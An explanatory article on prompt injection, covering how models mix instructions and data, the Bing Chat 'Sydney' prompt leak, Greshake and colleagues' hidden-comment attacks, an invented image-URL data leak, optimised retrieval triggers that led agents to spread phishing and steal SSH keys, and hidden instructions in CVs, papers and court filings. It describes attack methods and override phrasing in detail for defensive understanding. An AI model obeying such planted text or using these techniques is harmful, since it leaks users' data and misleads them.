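# Prompt injection, manipulated outputs and silent data leaks in language-model systems

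## How language models mix instructions with data

Prompt injection is the insertion of instructions into text that a language model reads, so that the model does what the writer of that text wants instead of what its user or developer wants. A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which short fragment, or token, is likely to come next and adding one. Companies train these models to follow requests in ordinary language and build them into chatbots, search engines, mail programs and coding tools, where much of the text the models process comes from strangers. Anyone who can get a sentence into that text has some chance of changing what the model does. The damage ranges from a slanted summary to the theft of private files, which can happen while the answer on the user's screen looks normal.

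### One sequence of text

Before a model answers, software assembles the text it will read, called the context window. The developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, come first. A mail assistant's system prompt might allow it to summarise and send mail but forbid it to act on requests inside messages. The user's request follows. Many products also search the web or a document store for passages relevant to the request and paste them in, a step called retrieval. The model receives the rules, the question and the pasted passages as one string.

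A model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software executes, for example to fetch a page or send an email. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving its result and choosing again. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into six steps. The agent receives the developer's and the user's prompts, retrieves documents if it has a store to search, reasons in writing if its design includes that, and writes a tool call. Software then runs the call and adds the result to the same context window as the prompts for the next round. After ten minutes of work, an agent's context window may therefore be full of web pages, files and error messages, most of them written by people the user doesn't know.

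Wang and colleagues treat the two prompts as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieval stores as something in between. Inside the context window, this ranking is marked only by tags that developers put before each stretch of text to show its role (system, user, tool output and so on). Developers train the model to give system text the most authority and to use tool output as information only. But the tags are tokens like any others, and nothing outside the model stops a sentence in a fetched web page from influencing the next tool call.

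Whether a model keeps instructions separate from data therefore depends on how well its training worked. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) give an example with no attacker in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* They set up a mail client on Phi-3-medium, with a system prompt that forbade acting on requests found in emails, and asked for a summary. One email, a friendly note about a team event, included a request to confirm receipt, and the model issued the call to send the confirmation.

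The same paper proposes a way to measure the problem. Take a task *s*, some data *d*, and a small extra question *x*. Put *x* next to the task in one run and inside the data in another, and compare what the model *g* produces:

$$\mathrm{sep}_p(g)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\;\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

Here the first slot of *g* holds instructions and the second holds data, 𝒟 is any measure of the difference between two distributions of outputs, and the average runs over many examples. A program that joined its two slots would score zero. Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so Zverev and colleagues check whether a telltale word appears in the output. In one item, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, an added question asks what a group of crows is called, and the telltale word is "murder". The practical score uses only the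 items where the model outputs the word when the question is placed with the instructions. It is the share of those items where the model does not output the word when the question is placed in the data. On a set of 9,160 items, none of the models they tested separated instructions from data well. Better prompt wording and further training either helped little or made the models less useful.

Newer models resist plain attacks better than those 2024 models did. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) hid an ordinary injected command in a web page that an agent had to summarise. The command worked in 0 to 2 percent of attempts on every model but one, where it worked in 26 percent. They doubt that the models resist by recognising where text came from, and they examined the models' internals to test this.

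Researchers wrapped identical copies of neutral web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded the words. Because the words never changed, the classifier could only learn the effect of the tag. The researchers then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output. If tags governed the model's internal state, the classifier should have identified these messages as tool output. Instead, it put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88 percent on average, and of "tool" at no more than 20 percent, because the style of the text affected the model's internal state more than the tag did.

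This also affected behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed and varied the words around it. The attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is reached, under a stated test) was 2 percent where the command registered least as user text and 70 percent where it registered most. They probed four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the finding may not carry over to the largest commercial systems. If it does, low success rates for familiar attacks are weak evidence that a model is safe, because it may only have been trained to resist those particular attacks. An adaptive attack, one revised against the particular defence under test, would then still succeed.

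### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct prompt injection, the user writes instructions meant to override the developer's. For example, someone using a translation app might ask for a pirate poem instead of entering text to translate, and get the poem. The developer is the victim, but the harm is often minor.

Indirect prompt injection puts instructions in content that the model reads for a user, such as a web page, an email or a file. For example, a job applicant can hide a line in a CV that tells a recruiter's screening system to approve it. The applicant never uses the system, and the recruiter who uses it doesn't know the line is there. Public examples of both direct and indirect injection appeared in Bing Chat in 2023.

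A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model produce what its safety training forbids, such as a recipe for a weapon. It can be combined with prompt injection, but it needs no text from a third party. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, keeps the two apart in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He finds that developers who equate them often dismiss prompt injection, because a chatbot that says something appalling embarrasses its vendor and not them. Usage is not settled, and OWASP and MITRE, whose lists of vulnerabilities security teams rely on, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. The US standards agency NIST did much the same in a taxonomy that Willison criticised in January 2024.

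Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but an injected request can be harmless in itself. For example, mail assistants routinely forward emails, and an injected request to forward one is wrong because of who made it. Zverev and colleagues point out that training based only on the content of a request does not address its source.

### Why the database remedy does not carry over

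Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written web page looks up a customer by joining a fixed command to whatever the visitor typed in the name box. If the visitor types a quotation mark and then some SQL, the quotation mark ends the name early and the database runs the rest as a command.

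Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out the command's structure from that alone. The visitor's text arrives separately, as the placeholder's value. Even if the text contains SQL, the database only searches for a customer with that name. This defence doesn't rely on recognising attacks, so it also works against ones nobody has thought of yet.

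On 8 December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that a database treats commands and values as different kinds of thing, whereas in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". A language model therefore has no equivalent of the placeholder that holds untrusted text in a database query. Filters that look for attacks, training that ranks instructions above data, and markers that label the data are all attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He advises developers to limit how likely and how damaging it is, and says a language model may be the wrong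 tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

This seems right as a description of current systems but less secure as a prediction, because predicting the next token does not in principle prevent a model from reliably tracking where text came from. Ye and colleagues found that models do carry an internal signal for who is speaking, but that a stranger's choice of words can set it. They leave open whether some other design or training could produce a signal that only the tags can set. David C hedges accordingly, with "may never" and "very possible". Willison is suspicious of the many products sold as able to detect and prevent these attacks, and David C warns against any that claim to "stop" them. OpenAI was more cautious about its own agent than these vendors are about their products. In October 2025 its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection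 "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces in *Prompt injection*.

The history of SQL injection is not reassuring either, even though that flaw has a complete remedy. David C says attacks peaked around 2010, when websites had come to depend on SQL but few had protected themselves, and that it took a decade of breaches to change the defaults. He considers the flaw rare on websites now, but US agencies issued an alert about it in March 2024 because software makers were still shipping products with it.

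### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

David C would rather have developers think of a language model as a confused deputy, a program that has legitimate authority and is misused by someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler there, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write to the system's billing file. Users did not have that permission, but they could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. According to a university lecture also titled *The Confused Deputy*, when a user named the billing file, the operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing data.

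Every check passed because the compiler had authority from both the system and the user, and its write request did not record which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to a file that includes the right to use it. Users can pass on only the rights they hold, so a user without access to the billing file cannot give the compiler a capability for it.

A conventional deputy can therefore be fixed. Language models are, in David C's words, "inherently confusable", because everyone's requests are merged into one sequence in the context window before the model makes any tool call, and the call carries no record of which sentence led to it. He advises assuming that an attacker who can inject text has direct access to every tool the model can use. He also passes on a rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have only a party's privileges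 while it processes that party's text. A mail assistant reading a stranger's message would then have no more power than the stranger, which would also make it much less useful.

Willison describes the conditions for data theft as a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent that has all three is open to exfiltration, the moving of private data to someone who is not entitled to it. Any egress, meaning a request or message that leaves the system for an outside address, can carry the data out, even a request to load an image. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft. The outward route is usually the easiest to remove, but it is also easy to overlook one of the ways data can leave.

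The trifecta is a rule for auditing a design. It does not estimate how often an attack would succeed, and it covers only data theft. An agent that can delete files, for example, can do damage without being able to send data out. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison discussed in November 2025, widens the third condition to include changing anything, and calls for human supervision whenever an agent meets all three conditions in one session. Willison welcomed the rule but objected that untrusted content and the ability to change things can be dangerous without the remaining condition. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that access to any system that matters already meets that condition.

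### An invented leak through three components

The trifecta is harder to spot when its parts lie in different components. Most products built on language models use output chaining, which means passing the output of one component (a model, tool, display or memory store) to another as input.

Suppose Ana, a finance manager, has an assistant with three components. A mail reader fetches her messages, and a summariser, which is a language model, condenses them. A display then shows the summary in her browser. Because summaries often include logos and charts, the display also fetches any picture whose address appears in the text.

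Ana has two messages this morning. In one, a colleague writes that the firm will bid 4,150,000 euros for a contract. The other is a brochure from an outside supplier. It ends with an instruction, in text too pale to see, for any model writing a summary to add a picture from the supplier's server and put the bid in the picture's address. Ana asks for a summary of her mail.

The mail reader passes both messages to the summariser in one context window. The summariser writes an accurate summary and, beneath it, a picture address that contains the bid, 4150000. The display then requests the picture, a single transparent dot, from the supplier's server. The server needs the address to know what to send back, so its log now contains the bid.

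| Component | What its log shows | Why the entry looks ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | 09:02:11, Ana's account, 2 messages read, no errors | Ana has the right to read her mail and had just asked for it |
| Summariser | 09:02:14, 1 request, 1,900 tokens in, 160 tokens out, no tool calls | The output is short, as a summary should be, and the model contacted nobody |
| Display | 09:02:15, summary shown, 1 outside picture fetched, 43 bytes, success | Newsletters and email signatures load outside pictures all day |

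This is a silent leak, exfiltration that leaves no sign in the answer shown to the user, and Ana reads a correct summary. It is also a zero-click attack, which needs no action by the victim beyond ordinary use of the product.

The summariser treated data as an instruction, but on its own it could only have produced an odd line of text. The display sent data outside the firm when it rendered that line, using a permission someone had granted so that logos would load. An auditor who checked each component separately for the trifecta of private data, untrusted content and external communication would not find it. The mail reader and the summariser handle private data and untrusted content but cannot send anything outside, while the display can send data out but has no access to the mailbox. Only the full chain has all three, and no component enforces the rule that the bid must stay inside the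 firm.

Data leaks through image URLs are common in real products. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) describes how they work and lists fourteen data-stealing attacks he wrote about between April 2023 and February 2025, including attacks on ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack.

Fuller logs would help Ana's firm somewhat. David C suggests keeping the model's complete input and output and every tool call, which would let an investigator match the number in the picture address to the colleague's note. But the investigator would need a reason to look, and a search for the number would miss it if the supplier had asked for it in encoded form. Prevention is more promising. The display could fetch pictures only from a short list of approved servers, or not fetch them at all, though too broad a list can still let data out, as it did in Microsoft 365 Copilot.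 The assistant could also summarise each message separately, so that the brochure and the bid never share a context window.

Information flow control is a more general approach. It labels data by origin and permitted readers, and enforces rules on where labelled data may go. The colleague's note would be labelled "this firm only", and the display would not put anything with that label into an outside address. The label must also apply to any summary of the note, but the summariser outputs text without labels, so designs such as CaMeL track them in ordinary software around the model.

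## Bing Chat in 2023: typed instructions and instructions hidden in web pages

People began to exploit prompt injection in 2022, when most products built on language models could only return text, so an attacker could do little more than make one print the wrong thing. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat connected a language model to a search engine and, through a browser sidebar, to the page the user had open. Text written by strangers could then change the model's behaviour.

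### Who found it and who named it

GPT-3 was a language model that OpenAI let other companies build into their own software for a fee. On 3 May 2022, Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble, an AI security company, reported to OpenAI that he could inject commands into GPT-3 while it was classifying text. He called the flaw "command injection". According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within thirty minutes, and the report stayed private until 22 September.

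On 13 May, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to "a prompt-injection attack", an equivalent of SQL injection that would make the model repeat its original instructions. Willison proposed the same name independently in September and usually gets the credit for it, but he has since pointed out that the tweet came four months earlier.

Riley Goodside drew wide attention to prompt injection with a working example, one of the GPT-3 experiments he posted on Twitter. He asked the model to translate a passage from English into French, but the passage was an order to ignore the directions above it and give a taunt as the translation. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside warned it in the instructions that the passage might contain directions designed to trick it. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, Selvi (2022) of the security firm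 NCC Group credits Cefalu with the first report and Goodside with making the flaw public.

Willison (2022) explained in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that developers should care because they were building products by joining a fixed instruction to whatever the user typed, as in a careless database query. He wanted an interface with separate slots for instructions and data. A reader replied that one of OpenAI's models already had both slots but still obeyed instructions placed in the data slot.

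Other proposed fixes did no better. Goodside suggested enclosing the user's text in quotation marks inside a fixed format, but Brian Mastenbrook found an input that seemed to get past it. Marco Buono showed that a second model used to detect injections would report none if the injected text contained an instruction to do so. Four days after his first post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection.

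Meanwhile, a recruitment startup had released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet mentioning remote work. Users soon got it to post gibberish and threaten to overthrow the president. It also recited its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work "in the 'we' form". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the episode. It caused the startup some embarrassment, but the bot had no private data to leak.

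### Hijacking a task and leaking a prompt

The pranks on the bot had two aims, which Perez and Ribeiro (2022) named and measured separately in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. Goal hijacking makes a model print a phrase the attacker chose instead of doing its task, while prompt leaking makes it print the developer's instructions.

Perez and Ribeiro took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page and built attacks from interchangeable parts. Each attack told the model to ignore its task and print a particular phrase, and most included a run of characters to separate this instruction from the text before it. According to their summary on the website of the company AE Studio, their standard attack, which used a phrase expressing hatred of humans, succeeded in 58.6 percent of attempts against text-davinci-002, the newest model they tested. Without the separating characters, the rate was 43.6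 percent.

The rate also depended on the phrase, rising to 70 percent for a harmless one and falling to 49.3 percent for a call to kill all humans. Any resistance the model had was apparently to the content of the request, since the source was the same each time. Zverev and colleagues later described this gap in training based on content alone.

The older models were harder to hijack. The same attack worked in 13.8 percent of attempts on text-ada-001, the smallest model, and in 30.5 percent on text-davinci-001, the newest model's immediate predecessor. This may be because models that are better at following instructions are also better at following an attacker's. The figures do not establish this, because the models differed in size and training, and text-babbage-001 was easier to hijack than the larger text-curie-001.

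Prompt leaking was less reliable. A plain order to print the instructions worked in 2.9 percent of attempts, while a request that resembled an editing task worked in up to 23.6 percent. But GPT-3's answers vary between runs, so a user who fails can try again, and one success reveals the prompt.

### The Sydney disclosure

Bing Chat answered questions in conversation, ran web searches and cited what it found. In February 2023 a Stanford student told it to ignore its earlier directions and reveal what they were. It printed a set of internal guidelines and Sydney, the codename its developers had given it. Ars Technica reported the disclosure on 10 February. Another student obtained the same information by posing as a developer at OpenAI. Microsoft acknowledged the issue and said its controls were continuously evolving.

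This was prompt leaking in a widely used product. A model can repeat any text in its context window, including the system prompt. A developer can add a rule that the prompt is confidential, but a user can try to persuade the model to ignore it. Bing Chat also had no way to check who was typing, so it could not verify a user's claim to work at OpenAI.

The disclosure could expose only what was in the student's session, which was Microsoft's instructions, the student's own messages and perhaps some search results. It gave no access to other people's conversations, the model's parameters or Microsoft's computers, and it changed nothing for other users. At first there was some doubt about whether the guidelines were genuine, since a language model can invent a plausible set of rules when asked for one. The second student's result and Microsoft's response largely removed that doubt.

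Developers should assume that users can read the system prompt, so they should keep passwords and business secrets out of it. Users who have read the rules in the prompt also know better how to attack them. Still, the harm from a direct injection is limited as long as the system has no more access than the person typing.

### When the page gives the orders

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. The attacker needs no access to the user's session and no knowledge of how the model works inside, only a way to put text in front of the model. Greshake and colleagues compared a model reading such text to running a stranger's program.

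An attacker can put the text on a web page and use search-engine optimization to raise the page's ranking, or put it in public code that programmers import. Attackers can also email it to a mail assistant. Users can introduce the text themselves by copying a passage from a website and pasting it into a chatbot without noticing that the passage includes it.

Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat through the sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, where the model could read the open page if the user allowed it. They put their instructions in an HTML comment, a note in a page's source that browsers don't display. They kept the page on their own computer so that strangers couldn't come across it.

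In one session, a researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked whether the user had plans. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked what topics they covered and whether they wrote under their real name. The user shared an article and a name. Bing Chat then offered a link to an exclusive website, with a personal code that was the user's name spelt almost backwards. When the user asked what the link was, Bing Chat urged them to click it, which would have sent the name to the attacker's site.

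The injected text had instructed the model to persuade the user without raising suspicion. The model added the small talk, flattery and exclusive club, none of which the text had mentioned. Greshake and colleagues suggested that a government trying to identify journalists or whistle-blowers could plant such text on pages those people visit.

The attack depended on several failures. The sidebar passed the page's invisible comment to the model along with the visible text, and the model treated it as an instruction. The comment kept affecting later answers, so Bing Chat could ask again if the user declined to give a name. The chat window also let the model hide a web address behind innocent-looking link text. Microsoft's filter ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it didn't stop the same kind of text when it came from a page.

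### Real products and mock-ups

Greshake and colleagues sorted the possible harms into six classes and demonstrated each of them. They ran some demonstrations on real products and others on their own chat program.

| Class of harm | Demonstration | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The assistant coaxes out the user's name and builds it into a link | Bing Chat and mock-up |
| Fraud | The assistant announces a gift card and asks the user to verify an account to claim it | Bing Chat |
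| Malware | The assistant recommends harmful links as updates or further reading | Bing Chat |
| Malware | A mail assistant looks up the user's contacts and sends the injected text on to them | Mock-up |
| Intrusion | The assistant fetches new orders from the attacker's server, or saves the injected text in its memory and obeys it again in a later session | Mock-up |
| Intrusion | Comments in an imported software package influence the code suggested to a programmer | GitHub Copilot |
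| Manipulated content | The assistant gives wrong summaries, partisan answers or hidden advertising, or suppresses a source | Bing Chat |
| Availability | The assistant stalls on background work, falls silent or runs useless searches | Bing Chat |

The mock-up used GPT-4 or an older OpenAI model, with tools for searching, fetching pages, handling mail and storing notes. Every tool returned content the researchers had prepared, and none could reach a real website or mailbox. The email worm and the reinfected memory therefore show that a model would carry out the whole chain of steps, but not that a particular mail product of 2023 would have let it. Greshake and colleagues had no access to the closest real equivalents, Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT's plugins.

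Injection against GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, was possible in small examples, but it depended heavily on the surrounding code and worked much less well in larger programs.

The evidence from Bing Chat is strongest for manipulated content. One hidden instruction told it to use nothing from *The New York Times*. When asked about the newspaper, Bing Chat said the *Times* was known for misinformation and ran further searches to support the claim. In one session, it cited an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification badge as proof that the newspaper had lost its credibility, which the article did not say. Another instruction made Bing Chat deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize and misreport a source that it summarised correctly without the injection. To catch these errors, users would have had to open the sources, not just check that the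 answers had citations.

One of the availability attacks was hard to notice, even for an attentive user. Bing Chat normally displayed its search queries. The injected text made it replace the letters with lookalike characters before searching, so the query looked right on the screen but the search engine received nonsense. Sometimes the model then made up an answer to the original question and cited the irrelevant results. The failure lay in output chaining, because the search engine accepted a corrupted query that the model had written.

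Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates because, they argued, a conversation has too many variables, including what the user asks first and how convincing the model remains under follow-up questions. They reported that their prompts often worked at the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show how little skill was necessary. The paper shows that these attacks were possible on a live product, but not how often they would have succeeded or how many users would have believed the false answers, some of which were blatant.

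The researchers who tested Bing Chat in 2023 were pessimistic about defences. A model that screens incoming text for instructions may itself obey them. A simpler model that cannot follow instructions may be safer, but it may miss disguised ones. Bing Chat decoded and obeyed an instruction disguised in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random letters. Training models to rank instructions by source came later.

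### Getting the text retrieved

These tests did not show whether a search system would select a planted text, because the sidebar read a page that the researchers had already opened. A search engine or a company's document store holds millions of texts and passes only a few to the model, so a planted text has no effect unless it is selected. Greshake and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence that this could happen, such as people who had put instructions for Bing Chat on their personal pages. The limitation matters less for assistants that read the current page or the latest email, since the user's own actions put the text in front of the model.

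Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested the objection and found that it held for ordinary injected text. They planted a malicious document in each of 11 standard collections, covering subjects such as finance and medicine. When they asked natural questions, the search never returned the malicious document.

They solved this by dividing the planted document into two parts. The attack fragment contains the instructions. The trigger fragment, a string of about ten tokens placed before the attack fragment, serves only to get the document retrieved and doesn't need to make sense to a reader.

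To see why this works, consider how such a search operates. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system converts the user's question in the same way and passes the closest documents, here the top five, to the language model. If *q* is the question, *d* the attack fragment, *x* the trigger fragment and *E* the embedding model, the attacker wants an *x* that makes this score as high as possible:

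$$f(x)=\mathrm{sim}\big(E(q),\;E(x\,\Vert\,d)\big)$$

The bars mean that *x* and *d* are joined into one text. Sim is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The planted document is selected if its score is higher than the fifth-best genuine document's. The attacker cannot see the genuine documents, so the best plan is to make the planted document's score as high as possible.

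Chang and colleagues adapted the cross-entropy method, an established search technique, because there are too many combinations of ten tokens to try them all. The method draws thousands of random strings, scores them and keeps the best. It then makes the tokens in those strings more likely in the next draw. Thirty rounds of 5,000 strings took 150,000 requests to the embedding model and cost $0.21 per question with one of OpenAI's models.

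On seven of the collections, five to ten tokens were enough to put the planted document in the top five almost every time. On two harder collections, the success rate typically passed 80 percent with around 15 tokens, somewhat less than the "near-100%" in the paper's abstract. Success depended on competition from genuine documents, and the size of the collection made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages, the fifth-best genuine passage had a similarity to the question of about 0.75 where the attack succeeded, and as much as 0.82 where it failed.

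### From a planted email to stolen keys

Chang and colleagues then tested whether a retrieved document would lead to real damage. They used the mailbox of one employee from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from the energy company. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote ten questions that the employee might ask, such as a request to summarise a workflow for confirming deals with brokers. For each question, the researchers planted one malicious email among the genuine ones. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and could search the mail, look up contacts, send messages and run programs. The researchers ran each test five times.

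The most successful version of the attack on GPT-4o placed the trigger fragment, then the expected question, then the instructions. It produced these average success rates:

| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives the attacker's answer | 16% | 4% |
| Agent sends an email with a phishing link | 84% | 74% |
| Agent sends an email that carries the injected instructions onward | 18% | 64% |
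| Agent sends the phishing link to all contacts | 98% | 84% |
| One agent runs a program that steals login keys | 2% | 22% |
| A team of agents runs a program that steals login keys | 80% | 36% |

The keys in the last two rows are SSH keys, files that let one computer log in to another. The user only asked an ordinary question, so this was a zero-click attack.

Retrieving the planted email was necessary for the attack but not sufficient. In the single-agent test of key theft, GPT-4o received the email every time but almost always declined to run the program. In the team test, one agent read the mail, a coordinator assigned the work and another agent ran the code. Chang and colleagues suggest that this last agent was easier to fool because it received only a program from a trusted agent, without the email or the user's question. This explanation is plausible and describes another case of output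 chaining, where a warning sign visible to one component is lost before the next one acts. But the researchers also rewrote the instructions for the team test, so the rise from 2 to 80 percent does not measure the effect of teamwork alone.

The mailbox results also suggest that the retrieval barrier may be lower than the paper's title implies, because an attacker who can guess what people will ask may not need the optimised trigger. Chang and colleagues compared their method with a much simpler one, which copies the expected question into the planted email. With GPT-4o, the simpler method got the email retrieved every time in four of the five tasks. In the fifth, the self-spreading email, it worked 56 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the optimised trigger.

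The attacker has to guess the user's question, but only approximately. The agents often reworded the question before searching, and the optimised email still came up. When Chang and colleagues paraphrased the questions as a defence, retrieval fell by less than ten percentage points on most collections, and an attacker who prepared for several phrasings made up the loss. They also tried a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, which should catch a string of unrelated tokens. It failed against an adaptive attack that repeated the malicious text until the filter rated it as more probable than the genuine documents.

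The attacker must also know or guess which embedding model the target uses. Triggers built for one of Alibaba's small Qwen models worked on an OpenAI model only 10 percent of the time, while triggers built for the OpenAI model worked in 74 percent of attempts on average across the models tested. Chang and colleagues tested only searches that rank by embeddings. They did not test systems that also match keywords or use a second model to re-rank the results, either of which might push a planted document back down.

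This answers the objection well for document stores and mailboxes that strangers can write to, but less well for web search, where engines use many other signals to rank pages. The success rates were also measured on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models resist plain injected commands better. On the open web, an attacker may not need a page to rank highly, because hidden text on a public page can reach an assistant when someone asks about that page, as happened in later cases.

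## Hidden text aimed at AI readers on the web, in papers and in court

In December 2024 *The Guardian* tested ChatGPT's search tool on a page that contained invisible text. The text could make the tool's assessment positive even when the page carried negative reviews. This is good evidence that hidden text could sway a widely used product. But the newspaper set up the test, so it does not show that anyone had misled a real shopper.

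People with something to gain have hidden text aimed at AI systems in CVs, scientific papers, court filings and web pages. Finding such text proves only that someone tried to manipulate an AI system. The attempt does harm only if a system reads the text, follows its instructions and is able to carry them out. Whoever finds the text usually can't see whether this happened, because the system runs on someone else's computer.

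### CVs and scientific papers

By October 2025, *The New York Times* had reported on job applicants who hid instructions to screening software in their CVs, often in white type. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists these "hire me" prompts among the low-impact or anecdotal cases that had made up most real-world prompt injection until then.

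A recruiter can expose hidden text in a CV by selecting everything on the page or pasting it into a plain-text editor. It is harder to tell whether the text helps the applicant. An applicant who gets an interview cannot know whether the hidden text or the rest of the CV was the reason, and an employer who never noticed the text has nothing to report. Public cases therefore probably over-represent failures.

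Some peer reviewers, the researchers who advise a journal or conference on whether to accept a paper, paste the manuscript into a language model and ask for an assessment. Some scientists have exploited this by hiding instructions to the model in their manuscripts. The commentary *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* describes 18 such manuscripts, discovered on the preprint website arXiv in July 2025. One instruction asked for a positive review only. Methods of hiding the text included colouring it white.

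One author planned to withdraw the affected paper, while another defended the hidden prompt as a legitimate test of whether reviewers followed the rules. The defence has some logic, because the text would not affect a reviewer who read the paper unaided. But an instruction to praise the paper also benefits its author whenever a reviewer breaks the rules. An instruction to include an odd but harmless phrase would have caught the same reviewers without helping the author. The commentary treats hiding prompts in papers as a new form of research misconduct.

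The 18 manuscripts are evidence of intent to influence reviews, but they don't show that any review changed. The count is also a poor measure of how common the practice was, because prompts that are worded unusually or hidden better are harder to find.

### Two court cases

Lawyers in Brazil put an instruction to AI systems in a court petition, according to Smith (2026) in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*. The instruction was to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge its documents, regardless of any other commands. The court's own software flagged and blocked the instruction.

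Smith, a lawyer at the firm Lewis Silkin, describes the text as an instruction to the court's system. Its wording would suit a language model used by the opposing lawyers just as well. If they had drafted their reply to the petition with one, they might have produced a weak reply without knowing why.

In the Connecticut case, *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, Matthew Elliott represented himself and sued the company over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. According to Ifrah Law's *In the Age of AI, Litigators Must Read Between the Lines*, he filed a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default" on 24 July 2026. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that the motion contained white text in 3-point type, about a millimetre high. The text was a request that any AI model reading the document agree with it and treat a clerk's earlier refusal as an error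 to correct in Elliott's favour.

Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. found the hidden text when he noticed unusual white space while reviewing the case on paper, according to Bush and Gray (2026) in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*. He ordered Elliott to explain himself at a hearing.

*Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes at length from Spader's 6 August order. Elliott hid text again after an earlier order had warned him against it. On the morning of the hearing he filed another document, with a hidden greeting and a hidden link to a YouTube video. He told the court he had been auditing its AI systems because some of its orders consisted of the single word "DENIED" and he doubted anyone was reading his filings. He said he had hidden the later messages as a joke, but Spader did not believe him.

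The hidden instruction changed no ruling, because the court does not use AI to review filings. While writing the order, however, Spader used Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian decision on prompt injection and AI features of the legal database Westlaw to check his authorities. He verified the results himself. The order therefore contradicts OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, which states that the court does not use AI at all. Hidden text could also reach a court through a foreign document passed to a translation model. Spader wrote that any incoming document, such as a witness statement or an expert report, could corrupt a tool's output.

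Connecticut's existing rule on AI in court filings requires people to verify what a model produces, but it did not cover tampering with what a model might read, as Elliott had done. Spader relied instead on the duty of candour and on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He compared the hidden text to a private communication with the judge, which is improper because the other side cannot see or answer it.

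As a sanction, he withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically, so Elliott must now file on paper. Elliott may continue his case and may use AI to prepare his documents if he verifies the results. The sanction fits the offence because white text doesn't show on a printed page, so a machine can't read it there. Bush and Gray believe this is the first US decision to penalise a prompt injection aimed at a US court.

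Smith suggests that the opposing lawyer may be a likelier victim of such text than the judge, because lawyers increasingly load an opponent's letters, statements and reports into software that summarises them or builds a chronology. He thinks the risk is easy to overstate for documents that predate a dispute, because their writers had no reason to address a reviewer's software. Material that people write when they expect to go to court carries more risk. Suppliers of legal AI told his firm that their products treat uploaded documents as untrusted reference material, but accepted that no system can certify a document free of injection.

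### What Google and Forcepoint found on public web pages

Court and peer-review cases come to light one at a time. Google's threat-intelligence researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each, to find out what people were planting on the open web. They published the results in April 2026.

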